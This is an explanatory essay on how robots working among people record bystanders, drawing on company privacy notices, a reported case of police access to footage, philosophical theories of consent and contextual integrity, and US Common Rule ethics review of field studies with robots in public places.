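# Consent and Recording When Robots Work Among People

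## What do robots record about the people around them?

Robots that work around people carry sensors that record whoever comes near. Delivery robots film sidewalks, cleaning machines measure their distance from travellers in airports, and transport robots in warehouses photograph the staff who cross their path. Few of these people have agreed to be recorded, and many do not know it has happened. Research ethics, data protection and biometric law, rules on monitoring workers, and city sidewalk rules all bear on what companies, employers and researchers owe them. How these apply depends on what the robots record, who sees the data and how long it is kept.

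### The people involved

Serve Robotics (2024) began to fill some Uber Eats orders with wheeled robots in Koreatown, a dense district of Los Angeles. In one of these deliveries, the customer is the robot's user. Serve is the fleet operator, the company that runs a group of robots and decides what they record and keep. A remote pilot may be watching the robot's live video and can steer it if it gets stuck. A woman who walks her dog past the restaurant is a bystander, a person a robot records or moves around who is neither its user nor its owner and has not agreed to take part.

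In a factory, the user might be a shift leader who sends a self-driving cart from one hall to another, and the bystanders might be a machine operator working beside the route, an electrician from an outside firm and a visiting lorry driver. It can be harder to tell who the fleet operator is. The *Data Privacy Statement* of idealworks, a Munich company whose iw.hub robot works in warehouses, dates from early 2024 or before and names the company as the party responsible for the robot's images. But only the customer's staff can open the images while they are still on the robot. Users appear in recordings too. Standard Bots' *Privacy policy* says the cameras on and around the company's robots may capture "you and your actions".

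### How many robots there are

The figures come from trade bodies, market analysts and the companies themselves, and they count robots, not the people the robots record. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots, which do commercial work outside manufacturing, were sold in 2025, up 24% on the year before. Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 of them, followed by hospitality and then cleaning. The federation counted sales from a sample of 238 suppliers and did not project the total to the whole industry, so the true number is probably higher. The 5 million industrial robots in the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* matter less here because most are arms fixed to one spot, often behind a fence.

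Estimates of the number of humanoids vary. The federation put 2025 sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) at about 7,000. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted about 18,500 humanoids in 2025 and close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026. *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (TechNode, 2026) gives about 19,100 for the same half-year. The sources differ more on where the machines went. IDC estimated that about 70% went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres and 30% into real work, while TechNode puts more than 70% in industrial and commercial use. Perhaps the same customers are classified differently in the two counts. If IDC is right, the people who meet a humanoid today are mostly students, exhibition visitors and laboratory staff.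 The factory and warehouse deployments that Sellers describes each cover one task in one controlled area.

Serve Robotics (2026) reported 2,000 deployed robots in 20 American cities at the end of 2025. However, its August results show that only 792 were making deliveries on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, including both indoor and sidewalk robots (Serve Robotics, 2026). The smaller figure is a better indication of how many are recording on a given day.

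### The sensors

*Data protection and Physical AI*, by the law firm CMS, describes cameras, microphones, depth sensors and LiDAR as essential to robots that learn, whereas some of these sensors could be optional in older automation. Each captures different information about a person.

Cameras capture the most about people. They can record faces, clothing, companions, number plates and phone screens, and the robot can add the time and place to each picture. Ordinary cameras work badly in the dark and do not measure distance directly. Starship's food and grocery delivery robots each have twelve cameras, according to the company's *What can we help you with?*.

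LiDAR measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to return, and builds a three-dimensional picture from the points where they land. Serve uses it to perceive the robot's surroundings, locate the robot and move it safely among pedestrians. It captures a person's position, height, build and movement, but not colour, and a sidewalk robot will generally collect too few points to make out a face.

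Depth cameras give a similar result at shorter range, measuring the distance to each point in the image. Manufacturers often put an ordinary colour camera in the same housing, so a robot whose specification lists only a depth camera may still take colour pictures.

Companies disagree about whether such readings are personal data, meaning information about a person who is identified or could be identified from it. idealworks classes LiDAR and depth images as non-personal because a human cannot read them. Eindhoven Airport's *Privacy statement* for its cleaning robots lists the distance between a visitor and the machine as personal data. The airport's view is safer because the definition depends on whether someone could work out who the person is. A series of scans showing an outline leaving the same front door at the same hour may be enough for that, even if a human cannot read the scans directly.

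A robot's microphones can pick up people its cameras cannot see, such as two neighbours talking behind a hedge. They record the voice and the words, but without other information the recording does not reveal whose voice it is. Serve Robotics' *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists audio recordings among the data the company's robots collect. According to its addendum for Australia, the cameras run continuously but the microphones record only when particular events trigger them. The general notice does not include this limit. The humanoid robot in Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice* may also capture heat signatures.

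### One recording in five stages

If the robot in Koreatown films the woman with the dog for four seconds, what happens to the footage depends on the fleet operator. The possibilities fall into five stages: sensing, live viewing, storage, labelling and secondary use.

**Sensing.** The robot's software has to detect the woman, estimate where she is heading and slow down or steer round her. It needs each image only for a moment, so avoiding a collision need not leave a stored record. The cleaning robots at Eindhoven point their cameras at the floor, blur the images, and immediately delete both the images and the distance readings on the machine. The cleaning contractor never receives them. A sidewalk robot has to point its cameras ahead to detect people at a distance, but it can still discard the images. Starship states that high-resolution images from autonomous driving generally stay on the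 robot only very briefly. If a company deletes everything, it has no footage to show what happened in an accident, and Serve gives evidence for accidents and disputes as one of its reasons for recording.

**Live viewing.** When a remote pilot watches, a person sees the people near the robot, whether or not anyone saves the video. The privacy policy of Coco (2022), another sidewalk delivery company, said that a pilot would watch the footage in real time and that staff might view it again later. Starship sends its remote assistants a lower-resolution feed and obscures it further to hide identities. This is a form of redaction, which means removing or obscuring faces, number plates, voices or bodies in a recording. Serve advertises "no human safety driver in the loop", but its Australian addendum describes staff who supervise the robots remotely and may intervene. Serve also expects to disclose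 personal information to service providers and group companies in Mexico, the Philippines and Colombia, whose work includes remote operation, so workers there may see pedestrians in Australia. Humanoids bring remote viewers indoors because, according to the International Federation of Robotics, most of their present uses often require a human to operate them remotely.

A retention period is how long a company keeps a recording before deleting it. Knightscope's *Privacy Policy* limits storage of raw video on its security robots to 30 days. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, for a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites, covers service logs, technical records that may include images and sound. Serve gives no specific period and ties retention to legal claims, regulation and its contracts with delivery partners.

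| Company | What it keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven Airport | Blurred images, distance readings | Deletes at once |
| Starship | High-resolution images from autonomous driving | Generally a very short time |
| Knightscope | Raw video on the robot | At most 30 days |
| idealworks | Images that may show people | At most 60 days |
| Boston Dynamics | Service logs that customers send | Six months after upload, if no longer needed |
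| Serve Robotics | Video and audio | No fixed period |

Stored recordings can end up with people the bystander never thought of, such as the police. 404 Media's *Serve food delivery robots are feeding camera footage to the LAPD* reported from internal emails that Serve gave Los Angeles police video in 2023 after someone tried to steal a robot in Hollywood. Serve's head of communications said the police had asked for the video before the company deleted it, and that Serve regularly deletes camera footage unless it is required to keep it. Serve's current notice promises to release recordings only in response to valid legal process. Coco's 2022 policy was broader, reserving a right to share data with the police in investigations of crimes against the company.

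**Labelling.** Before a model can learn from video, someone often has to label what is in it, such as pedestrians and dogs. This stage is the least documented. Serve lists training AI models as a purpose but does not describe who prepares the images. Boston Dynamics is more open about human review, and warns customers to send only images and sound that they are comfortable for its engineers to view or hear. Customers can also switch off image logging, but the bystanders a robot films have no part in that choice. idealworks tries to remove people from images before training starts. Its software detects people and blacks them out, a second pass checks for anything missed, and the system deletes the image if any trace of a person remains.

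**Secondary use** means using a recording for a purpose other than the one it was made for, such as training AI on navigation video. Serve Robotics says on its *Safety & Privacy* page that it collects only the personal details it needs to navigate safely. Its privacy notice lists pedestrian movement patterns among the data its robots gather. It also lists secondary purposes, including training AI, sharing marketing and analytics data with authorised third parties, and modelling human movement "for various applications". The two texts do not flatly contradict each other, because a company could collect only what navigation requires and then reuse it, but a pedestrian who read only the *Safety & Privacy* page would not expect these other uses. The Australian addendum is narrower and rules out using the footage for marketing to individuals.

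Most disputes over recording concern what happens after the robot has steered around a person. The Hollywood case was about stored video, the arguments over training are about reusing recordings, and the Chicago lawsuits are about whether robots collect biometric identifiers from the people they pass.

### How a robot differs from a fixed camera

Like a shop's security camera, a sidewalk robot films people who never agreed to it. The camera stays in one place, so the owner can put a sign at the door and a customer who objects can go elsewhere. The robot moves from street to street, so residents can't avoid it by staying away from one spot. Eleshin, Iradukunda and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University in Kigali, argue that robots which move on their own can also reach private information that would otherwise be out of range.

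Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that people used to start their encounters with technology by opening an app or typing an address. A robot can approach a person first, and that person may be unable to tell whether software or a distant human is controlling it, or which company is behind it. Security researcher Brittany Postnikoff recounts in Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?* that in 2019, robots at Incheon Airport in South Korea guided travellers, scanned boarding passes and took photographs. She searched the websites of the airport and of LG, which had built the robots, and found no privacy policy for them and no statement of which company was responsible for the data.

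A robot's function can change without any difference that the workers around it would notice. idealworks found that LiDAR and depth images were enough for many tasks, but when it added features to recognise and remember obstacles, it needed camera images from daily operation to train them. The owner of a fixed camera can also install new software, including face recognition, but a robot usually has more sensors that an update can use.

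Better rules for deleting data don't address the effects of a robot's physical presence. A robot that stored nothing would still make a man with a pram step aside. Its presence also affects how people behave. In a 2017 experiment that Postnikoff describes, students repeatedly let a test robot presented as a delivery machine into a locked dormitory, even though some of them realised it could have been carrying a bomb.

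### Consent, notice and opt-out

Consent is agreement given in advance by someone who is informed, free to refuse and able to withdraw. Companies rarely seek it from bystanders. Eindhoven Airport and idealworks rely on "legitimate interest", a ground in European law that can allow a company to process personal data without consent.

Notice means telling people that they are being recorded, by whom and why, without asking their permission. Serve's robots in Australia and Cognite's humanoid carry visible notices with a QR code. By the time a person is close enough to scan the code, the robot's cameras have filmed them.

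An opt-out permits recording unless the person refuses. Where signs fail, Postnikoff proposes a button on the robot that explains its sensors and lets people opt out of what it has already collected. Serve's notice sets out rights of access and deletion for residents of some American states, but excludes information the company collects in public spaces. Anyone may object to idealworks processing their images, but the company warns that it may be unable to find the images because it does not identify the people in them. It would need a way to recognise people who object before it could act on their objections.

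## Can a passer-by consent to a robot?

A passer-by can consent to a robot if someone stops her, explains what it records and waits for an answer. This almost never happens on a sidewalk. Anyone who wants to justify the recording has to argue instead that people agree to it by going out in public, or that nobody needs their agreement.

### What valid consent requires

Consent changes what another person may do. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines it as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the consenting person is free to act, and taking on a duty not to interfere. A patient who consents to an operation gives the surgeon a right to cut that the surgeon did not have before. A man who would not mind lending his bicycle has not consented to anyone taking it, because not minding does not give anyone that right.

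The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent as voluntary and given by someone who is informed and has the capacity to decide. Codes for research on people add the right to withdraw. Consent also has to cover the particular purpose. For example, someone who lets a friend handle his finances has not agreed to let the friend publish them. The consent of the woman walking her dog in Koreatown would have to meet each of these conditions.

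To consent, a passer-by would need to know what the robot records, who sees it, how long the company keeps it and what else the company may do with it. She can learn some of this from a QR code on the robot, but by the time she scans it the robot has already recorded her. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, doubts that better notices would be enough, because they assume that people can understand every relevant fact at the moment they choose. *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), which concentrates on health and care, argues that the capabilities of AI-driven robots are so hard to understand that valid consent may be impossible. That seems too strong for simple machines. Patients consent to surgery without knowing how anaesthetics work, and "this robot blurs its pictures and deletes them at once" would inform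 most adults well enough. The main difficulty arises when a company keeps footage for purposes it has not yet chosen, because it cannot tell people what they would be agreeing to.

Some passers-by may lack the capacity to consent, since a sidewalk robot meets toddlers, people with dementia and people walking home drunk. A robot that passes in four seconds cannot check whether they understand, as a doctor can with a patient. Even in nursing homes, where staff know the residents, ethics experts for the HRI Value Compass, a guide for robot designers, doubted that patients could truly consent to a robot's data collection (*Privacy*). Robots on streets have been studied less than robots in healthcare. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 papers for the same guide, 24 of them about healthcare, and left out transport robots.

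A passer-by can refuse to talk to a robot by ignoring it, crossing the road or turning back, but its camera can still record them. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025), a study of a social robot in a church, describes a "conscientious objector", a visitor who avoids the robot and does not want others to see them using AI in public. Workers may be even less free to refuse, because their employer has power over their jobs.

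She may be glad that the robot detects her, because otherwise it might hit the dog. That does not mean she agrees to the use of her recording to train AI, and an operator who wanted her consent for training would have to ask for it separately. If she later changed her mind, the operator would have to find her in its recordings, which idealworks warns may be impossible. Deleting the file would not undo any training already done.

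There are also too many people to ask. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of cleaning robots at an airport, filmed many hundreds of passers-by. The researchers judged that asking all of them was not feasible, so they wore signs and kept their cameras in plain view. Cornell's ethics board waived consent for a study of trash-barrel robots, *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), partly for the same reason. The difficulty of asking may justify going ahead without consent, but it does not mean the people on the video consented.

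### Is walking down the street a form of consent?

John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, argued that people can consent to a government without saying so. He thought owning land in a country, lodging there or merely travelling on its highways was enough. A robot operator could similarly argue that people know sidewalks are public, and that by using a sidewalk they agree to the robots on it.

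David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that consent of this kind exists only where a person believes that the matter depends on his choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages cannot freely choose to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man would drown if he left, so his staying does not show that he accepts the captain's authority.

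Avoiding a robot is much easier than leaping into the ocean, so this part of Hume's objection is weaker on a sidewalk. His point about belief still applies. The woman with the dog probably does not think she is deciding anything about video by walking there, and she may have lived on the street for years before the robots came. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settled in a country already knowing its laws. The nearest equivalent might be a shopper who reads about a robot trial at the entrance to a mall and goes in even though there is another mall nearby.

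Simmons also rejects Locke's argument, but he thinks that silence can be real consent. In his example, a chairman tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at eight and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented because their silence meets five conditions:

1. They know that the situation calls for their consent.
2. They have a reasonable time in which to object, and know how to do it.
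3. They can tell when that time is over.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy. It would not be if the board's traditions required a back handspring.
5. Objecting does not cost them dearly, for example through dismissal or prison.

Silence on a sidewalk fails the first three conditions, because nobody asks for objections and there is no set period for making them. It usually fails the fourth too, because a person who shouts at a robot may not reach anyone who can act on the objection. Most encounters meet only the fifth, since little happens to a person who objects to a delivery robot.

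Putting up signs would not get consent from passers-by. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* summarises an example from the legal philosopher Raz, in which a notice says that everyone who enters a park must follow certain rules. People typically go in to enjoy the park, without intending to take on an obligation. For Raz, behaviour counts as consent only if the person believes that it will change what others are bound or entitled to do, and that observers will understand it that way. A sign about robots gives useful notice, but someone who walks past it on the way to the shops has not agreed to anything.

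*Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022) tries to revive tacit consent by defining it as the absence of active dissent. On a sidewalk, this definition would let a robot's operator count everyone who had not protested as consenting. But people can object only to what they know about, and someone who thinks the robot just delivers food has no reason to object to its recordings being used to train AI.

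A better argument for recording is that it needs no consent, because people accept that others see them in public. Nissenbaum (1998) sets this argument out fully in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* before rejecting it. On this view, if you walk downtown in a red sweater, you have shown it to everyone there. You cannot expect them to look away, forget it or keep quiet about it, and a rule that made them do so would restrict their freedom. The church study also holds that people generally cannot expect privacy in public, although it says the lines blur in sensitive settings.

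The philosopher Jesper Ryberg extended this argument to cameras. He argued that if an old woman, Mrs Aremac ("camera" spelled backwards), does not violate anyone's privacy by watching the street from her window, then neither does CCTV. Lever (2007), in *Mrs. Aremac and the Camera*, answered that the comparison ignores politics, because government surveillance needs a different justification from an old woman's curiosity. A delivery company falls between the two. It cannot arrest anyone, but one such company, Serve, has given footage to the police.

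### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum accepts that people can see the sweater, but she worries about what becomes possible when someone records such facts and combines them. She quotes a detective novel in which a murder suspect says he was jogging in Central Park at the time of the crime. Hundreds of people saw him, but he has no alibi because none of them noticed him. She also imagines a father observed by four strangers. One sees him in a blue polo shirt, another sees him buying wine, a third overhears him discussing his son's schoolwork and a fourth sees him at a march for gay and lesbian rights. No single observation threatens him, but a database can combine them and keep them indefinitely. A company with robots on every street might be able to do this, though a neighbour could not.

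*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) developed this into a theory that using information outside the setting it came from violates privacy if it breaks that setting's norms. A patient expects a doctor to share her diagnosis with a specialist, but not with her employer. The theory describes each flow of information by five features, and a neighbour's glance differs from a training video in four of them.

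| Feature | A neighbour at a window | A robot's video reused to train AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman with the dog | The woman with the dog |
| Sender | The woman, by walking past | The fleet operator |
| Recipient | One neighbour | People who label the video and train the model |
| Type of information | A passing impression | Images, perhaps sound, with time and place |
| Terms | She can see the neighbour too, and the neighbour soon forgets | The company decides how long to keep it and how to use it |

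A departure from established norms is a warning sign, but it may be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the setting. People use a sidewalk to get about safely and to meet one another. An image that a robot uses to avoid a collision and then discards serves the first purpose. Using images to train the robot to recognise pedestrians better arguably does too, although blurred images might be enough. Modelling pedestrians' movement for "various applications", which Serve's notice allows, is much harder to defend.

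Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that contextual integrity (CI) fails for technology that severely disrupts a setting's norms, because it needs an established practice to compare with the new one. Web search had none, so Nissenbaum borrowed the confidentiality rules of libraries. Prégent objects that, in Nissenbaum's own theory, norms are legitimate because they developed in a particular setting, so they cannot simply be applied to another. She adds that people with different politics and ethics will disagree about which norm should prevail, and concludes that the theory can judge disruptive technologies only in retrospect.

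Borrowing is less of a problem for sidewalks, which had their own customs long before robots arrived. It is harder to choose what to compare a robot with, because its video looks intrusive beside a neighbour's glance and ordinary beside a doorbell camera. Prégent also cites the legal scholar Lisa Austin, who objected that once a society is used to public surveillance, the theory cannot explain what is wrong with it. This is the most worrying criticism for robots, because a company could record a little more each year until people expected it, and their expectation would then count in the company's favour.

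Nissenbaum accepts that the relevant norms sometimes can't be found, but she thinks other theories of privacy do no better in those cases. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she describes another gap, in which raw signals, such as those from motion detectors, seem to have no meaning and so escape the norms entirely. LiDAR readings might escape them too, until software detects a person in them.

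### Consent to physical risk

*A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* criticises discussions of consent for emphasising information, although robots also intrude on people physically. A robot that recorded nothing could still knock someone over. Unlike a recording, which a company can at least in principle delete, an injury such as a broken hip cannot be undone.

People already use their bodies to tell others how close to come. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, propose consent as a research area of its own, drawing on work about touch, gaze and personal distance. A robot could treat a step back as a refusal to let it come closer. But it should not treat giving way as agreement, since a man with a pram may step aside only to avoid a collision.

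In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to assess its risks and benefits. Introducing Google Glass was an experiment in this sense, while building a bridge of a known design is not. A company that introduces an experimental technology is therefore running a social experiment, whether or not it calls it one. How well this describes robots depends on the effect. Operators have had years to learn how often small delivery robots bump into people, but people have much less experience with humanoids in crowds or dozens of robots on one block. *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) points out that university scientists who experiment on the public usually have to follow research ethics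 rules, while companies that do much the same often do not.

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, thought that informed consent should govern such experiments. Van de Poel disagrees. It may be impossible to identify everyone whom a technology affects, and even if a company could ask them all, each person would have a veto, however large the benefit to others. Some risks of a new technology are also unknown, so nobody can give people the information they would need. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel replies that if the group must be unanimous, each member would have a veto, and if a majority is enough, he doubts that this is still informed consent.

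His argument is convincing for small risks spread over many people. Suppose a robot had a one-in-a-million chance of injuring each person it passed. Few people would want to stop and discuss that risk, but a fleet that passed 10,000 people a day would injure someone about every hundred days. The operator could predict roughly how many people would be injured but not who, so it could not get the victims' consent beforehand. It makes more sense to ask whether the deliveries are worth those injuries, whether the company has done enough to prevent them, and who will pay for them.

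Cyclists and drivers also put pedestrians at risk without asking. Most pedestrians ride or drive at times, or rely on people who do, so the risks and benefits are shared to some extent. But a person may dodge delivery robots every day and never order a meal from one. Dodging them is harder if she is blind or uses a wheelchair. Van de Poel's sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment include extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, compensation for harm that cannot be reversed, gradual expansion, and the ability to stop the experiment.

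Another of his conditions is that people can withdraw, which is difficult when the experiment takes place where they live. Mollen (2023) describes laboratories whose residents are constantly exposed to experiments and data capture. People might have to move house to withdraw completely from such a laboratory, or to avoid a busy robot route.

Individual consent is still the right standard when a robot singles someone out, for example by taking her arm to guide her across a lobby. The operator knows whom to ask, and that person can refuse without stopping the service for anyone else.

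### Four substitutes for individual consent

**Democratic authorisation.** A city council can allow robots on its sidewalks, set conditions and later change its mind. Van de Poel wants a democratically legitimate body to approve each experiment, which he regards as a form of collective consent. Such approval gives residents someone to hold responsible and lets them decide together on things none of them controls alone, such as how many robots a narrow street can take.

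A majority vote does not mean that the people who were outvoted have consented. Simmons describes the paradox in Rousseau and other philosophers who held that only personal consent can bind a person and then let the majority bind everyone else. Hume observed that in the revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred decided for nearly ten million people. Children, tourists and commuters from the next town have no vote. An official can survey people directly, as one did in a Chicago ward, but those who answer may not be typical. Van de Poel worries about a tyranny of the majority, so he also requires that people can influence the experiment and withdraw from it.

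**Hypothetical consent.** An operator could also argue that any reasonable person would have agreed. This test is useful when designing a robot because it can rule out practices that nobody would accept after a plain explanation, and it takes some account of people who cannot answer, such as toddlers.

Hypothetical consent does not show that anyone agreed. Simmons distinguishes acts that express consent from acts that merely suggest a person would have consented. The woman's calm walk past the robot may suggest that she would have said yes, but it gives the operator no right. The philosopher Jean Hampton objected that hypothetical consent implies the idea of authority in Plato's *Republic*, where especially wise and virtuous people rule. On a sidewalk, the person deciding what is reasonable would often work for the operator, which benefits if the answer is yes. If the woman says no, her refusal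 overrides any hypothetical consent.

Letting people opt out protects those who object most strongly without letting any one of them veto the whole service. It could also make silence count as consent under Simmons's conditions, if people knew about the choice, had time to make it and could do so easily.

An opt-out does not help people who do not know there is anything to refuse. It also puts the work on objectors, who may have to refuse several companies separately. To respect a refusal, an operator may need to recognise the person using the biometric data she did not want it to have. Opting out of recording is also easier than opting out of the robot's presence, because the robot cannot change its route for every person who objects.

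A city could set limits on delivery robots that apply whether or not anyone consents. It could ban face recognition, require robots to delete navigation images at once, cap their speed and make them stop for anyone in their way. These rules would protect a baby as much as an adult who reads privacy notices. Nissenbaum's 2011 article supports this approach, arguing that each setting needs its own rules on what websites may collect and share. Fixed limits also answer part of Austin's objection, because they stay in force when people get used to being filmed.

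Privacy rules that people cannot waive can be paternalistic. Simmons makes a similar complaint about rights that nobody can give up, and asks why a man should not sell his right of self-defence for $100 to a friend who would never hurt him. A robot enthusiast might likewise be happy for a company to keep his video. But a camera that films him on a busy street also films everyone around him, so the company would need to remove the others from the video or record him somewhere else.

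Limits on speed and storage do not give residents a say in whether the robots should be there. Someone also has to write the limits and check that operators follow them. A company that writes its own limits can loosen them when it finds a new use for the footage, so limits are more reliable when they are set by law or as conditions of a permit.

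## When must researchers ask the people their robots meet?

An American university team that sends a robot into a crowd usually needs approval from an ethics board, but it often does not need consent from the crowd. These boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, follow the Common Rule, the federal policy on research involving people. The rule treats little of what people do on a street as private, and it lets a board waive consent if the risk is small and the research could not practicably be done otherwise.

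### How the Common Rule works

The rule dates from 1991. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other federal departments and agencies revised it substantially in 2017. The current text is *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, which was up to date as of 4 June 2026.

The Common Rule, the US policy for protecting people in research, applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. HHS lists about twenty departments and agencies that follow it, including the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense and Transportation. Under the rule, research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A team that films pedestrians for a paper on how they react to robots is doing research, but a technician who watches the same video to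 find out why a wheel jammed is not.

A living person becomes a human subject if the researcher learns about them through an intervention or interaction, or obtains or uses private information that identifies them. Interventions include changing someone's surroundings for research, such as by sending a robot up to a man eating his lunch, but filming a cleaning robot that an airport already uses is not an intervention.

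Behaviour counts as private information only where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording it. Crossing a plaza does not qualify, but a conversation there might, because two friends on a bench may reasonably expect that nobody is recording their words even though they know others can see them. A robot with a microphone could therefore collect private information where a robot with only a camera would not.

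The information must also be identifiable, meaning the researcher could readily tell whose it is. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) reports doubts about this test, because AI is making it easier to identify people from data that once seemed anonymous. The rule requires federal agencies to re-examine this definition at least every four years.

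Research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule if it only observes public behaviour, even with video and sound, and meets one of three criteria. The first is that the researcher's records do not readily identify people. The second is that disclosing people's responses would not expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, job, education or reputation. The third, for research that meets neither of these, is a limited review of the privacy safeguards by an ethics board. Clear video of faces would normally fail the first criterion but could still meet one of the others.

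The exemption is narrower for children. It covers observing them only if the researchers take no part in the activities they observe, and the limited review is not available. A researcher who steers a robot up to a table where a toddler is sitting has arguably taken part.

A robot that approaches people for an experiment does more than observe them, so its researchers will usually need informed consent or a waiver. Another exemption covers brief, harmless experiments, but only with adults who agree beforehand. To waive consent, a board must find that the study meets all of these conditions:

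1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the level of risk in daily life.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use a version that identifies nobody.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, people will receive further relevant information after taking part.

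A small, slow robot probably poses minimal risk. A heavy humanoid in a crowd may not.

Researchers can ask people for "broad consent" to store their identifiable information and reuse it in studies nobody has planned yet. If someone refuses, no board can override that refusal with a waiver, which oddly leaves them better protected than someone the researchers never asked.

### A European comparison

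Ethics review requirements vary between European countries. Brown, Pelikan and Broth, who filmed cleaning robots at a European airport for *Walking with Robots*, did not need an ethics board's review because neither their university nor the country required it for non-biomedical research. They did their own ethics review, registered their data collection, and followed national data protection law and the guidelines of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Sweden is stricter and requires ethics review of research that processes sensitive personal data, such as information about health or religion.

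An American team at the same airport probably would not have needed the passengers' consent either. The researchers had not put the robots there, and walking to a gate is not private behaviour, though the camera they mounted on one robot during one session makes the case a little less clear. The two systems differ more in who decides. HHS advises American institutions not to let researchers decide whether their own studies are exempt, whereas the airport team judged its own project.

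### Three studies in public places

*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* describes a study in which Cornell researchers put two motorised trash barrels in Astor Place, a busy Manhattan plaza, for two weeks in the autumn of 2022. Two research assistants sat near the edge of the seating area and secretly steered the barrels by joystick. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study because a hidden person operates a machine that seems to act by itself. Each barrel had a visible camera that recorded video and sound in all directions. Two more cameras, high on a coffee shop wall, went mostly unnoticed.

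The team put up no signs because it wanted natural reactions. It analysed 274 interactions and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. The organisation that manages the plaza gave written permission. After people had used a barrel, an interviewer asked for their spoken consent to the interview and to the use of the video. The researchers did not collect signatures, since a signed form would have been the only record linking a person to the study. They did not seek consent from passers-by who were only incidentally involved.

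The researchers also deployed the barrels in Brooklyn. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) reports that the two deployments lasted 20 hours in total. In Gothamist's *These 'trash bots' have been helping keep Brooklyn's Albee Square clean*, a worried passer-by asks why a trash can has a camera on it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, studied whether strangers would help a robot that was unsure what to do. They built a white box on wheels, about the size of a sidewalk delivery robot, and drove it up to a puddle with leaves in it on the University of Sydney campus. Two lenses then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a screen asking for help. One researcher steered the robot with a gamepad, while another listened through a video call and chose the replies on the screen.

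A camera about five metres from the robot filmed everyone who passed. In 15.5 hours, passers-by helped the robot 29 times. The researchers interviewed 24 people who had engaged with it and 21 who had noticed it and moved on. A university ethics committee approved the study. The interviewees gave spoken consent. The researchers did not ask the other people on the video for consent, but blurred their identifiable features.

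At the airport, by contrast, the robots were already doing their ordinary work. The researchers recorded six hours of video, mostly with two handheld cameras. They used signs with a camera symbol and a university logo to tell people that they were recording for research, and the robot carried a similar sign. They stopped filming bystanders who seemed uncomfortable. The airport authority gave written permission, and the cleaners who guided the researchers consented. No passenger approached the researchers to ask about the recording or to withdraw. The researchers blurred the faces in the extracts they published.

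### Does difficulty excuse researchers from asking?

Asking everyone would have been impossible in Sydney. The team's counts of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people walked past, some probably counted more than once. At the busiest site, 28 people passed every minute. If explaining the study and hearing an answer took one minute, the team would have needed 28 researchers there at once, but it had three on site.

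The waiver, however, applies only if the *research* would be impracticable without it, and an advisory committee to HHS has stressed that this is not the same as consent being hard to obtain. Researchers should therefore first consider whether they could do the study while filming fewer people. A camera that started only when someone stopped beside the Sydney robot would have filmed most of the helpers and missed most of the commuters. It would also have missed the people who glanced at the robot and kept walking, whom the researchers wanted to understand. So some wide filming was justified, but the researchers did not need to keep recognisable faces of people who never looked at the robot.

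Researchers also worry that people act differently if they are asked first. The Cornell team had a better reason to leave out signs than the airport team would have had, because it was studying how people make sense of an unexplained robot, and a sign would have explained it. At the airport, the robots' work was already public, so the signs revealed little. Passengers still treated the camera crew as part of the airport, which suggests that a notice about filming need not ruin a study.

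When Cornell researchers interviewed people about the barrel robots at Astor Place, many asked whether the camera was recording and who else could see the video. They also wanted to know who had put the robots there and why. The researchers concluded that the answers would change how people dealt with the robots. When researchers do seek consent, the Common Rule requires them to give the information that a reasonable person would want, and these interviews are good evidence of what that information is.

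Difficulty alone is not a good reason for failing to ask people for consent. If it were, filming 13,000 people without asking would be easier to justify than filming 13, and researchers could avoid asking by choosing a busier street. The other conditions for a waiver prevent this by requiring low risk, no harm to people's rights, and data that identifies nobody if such data would serve the study equally well. The Cornell paper reports that its board found minimal risk, impracticability and no adverse effect on rights and welfare. It does not mention findings on whether the team could have used unidentifiable data or should inform people afterwards, though the board may have considered both.

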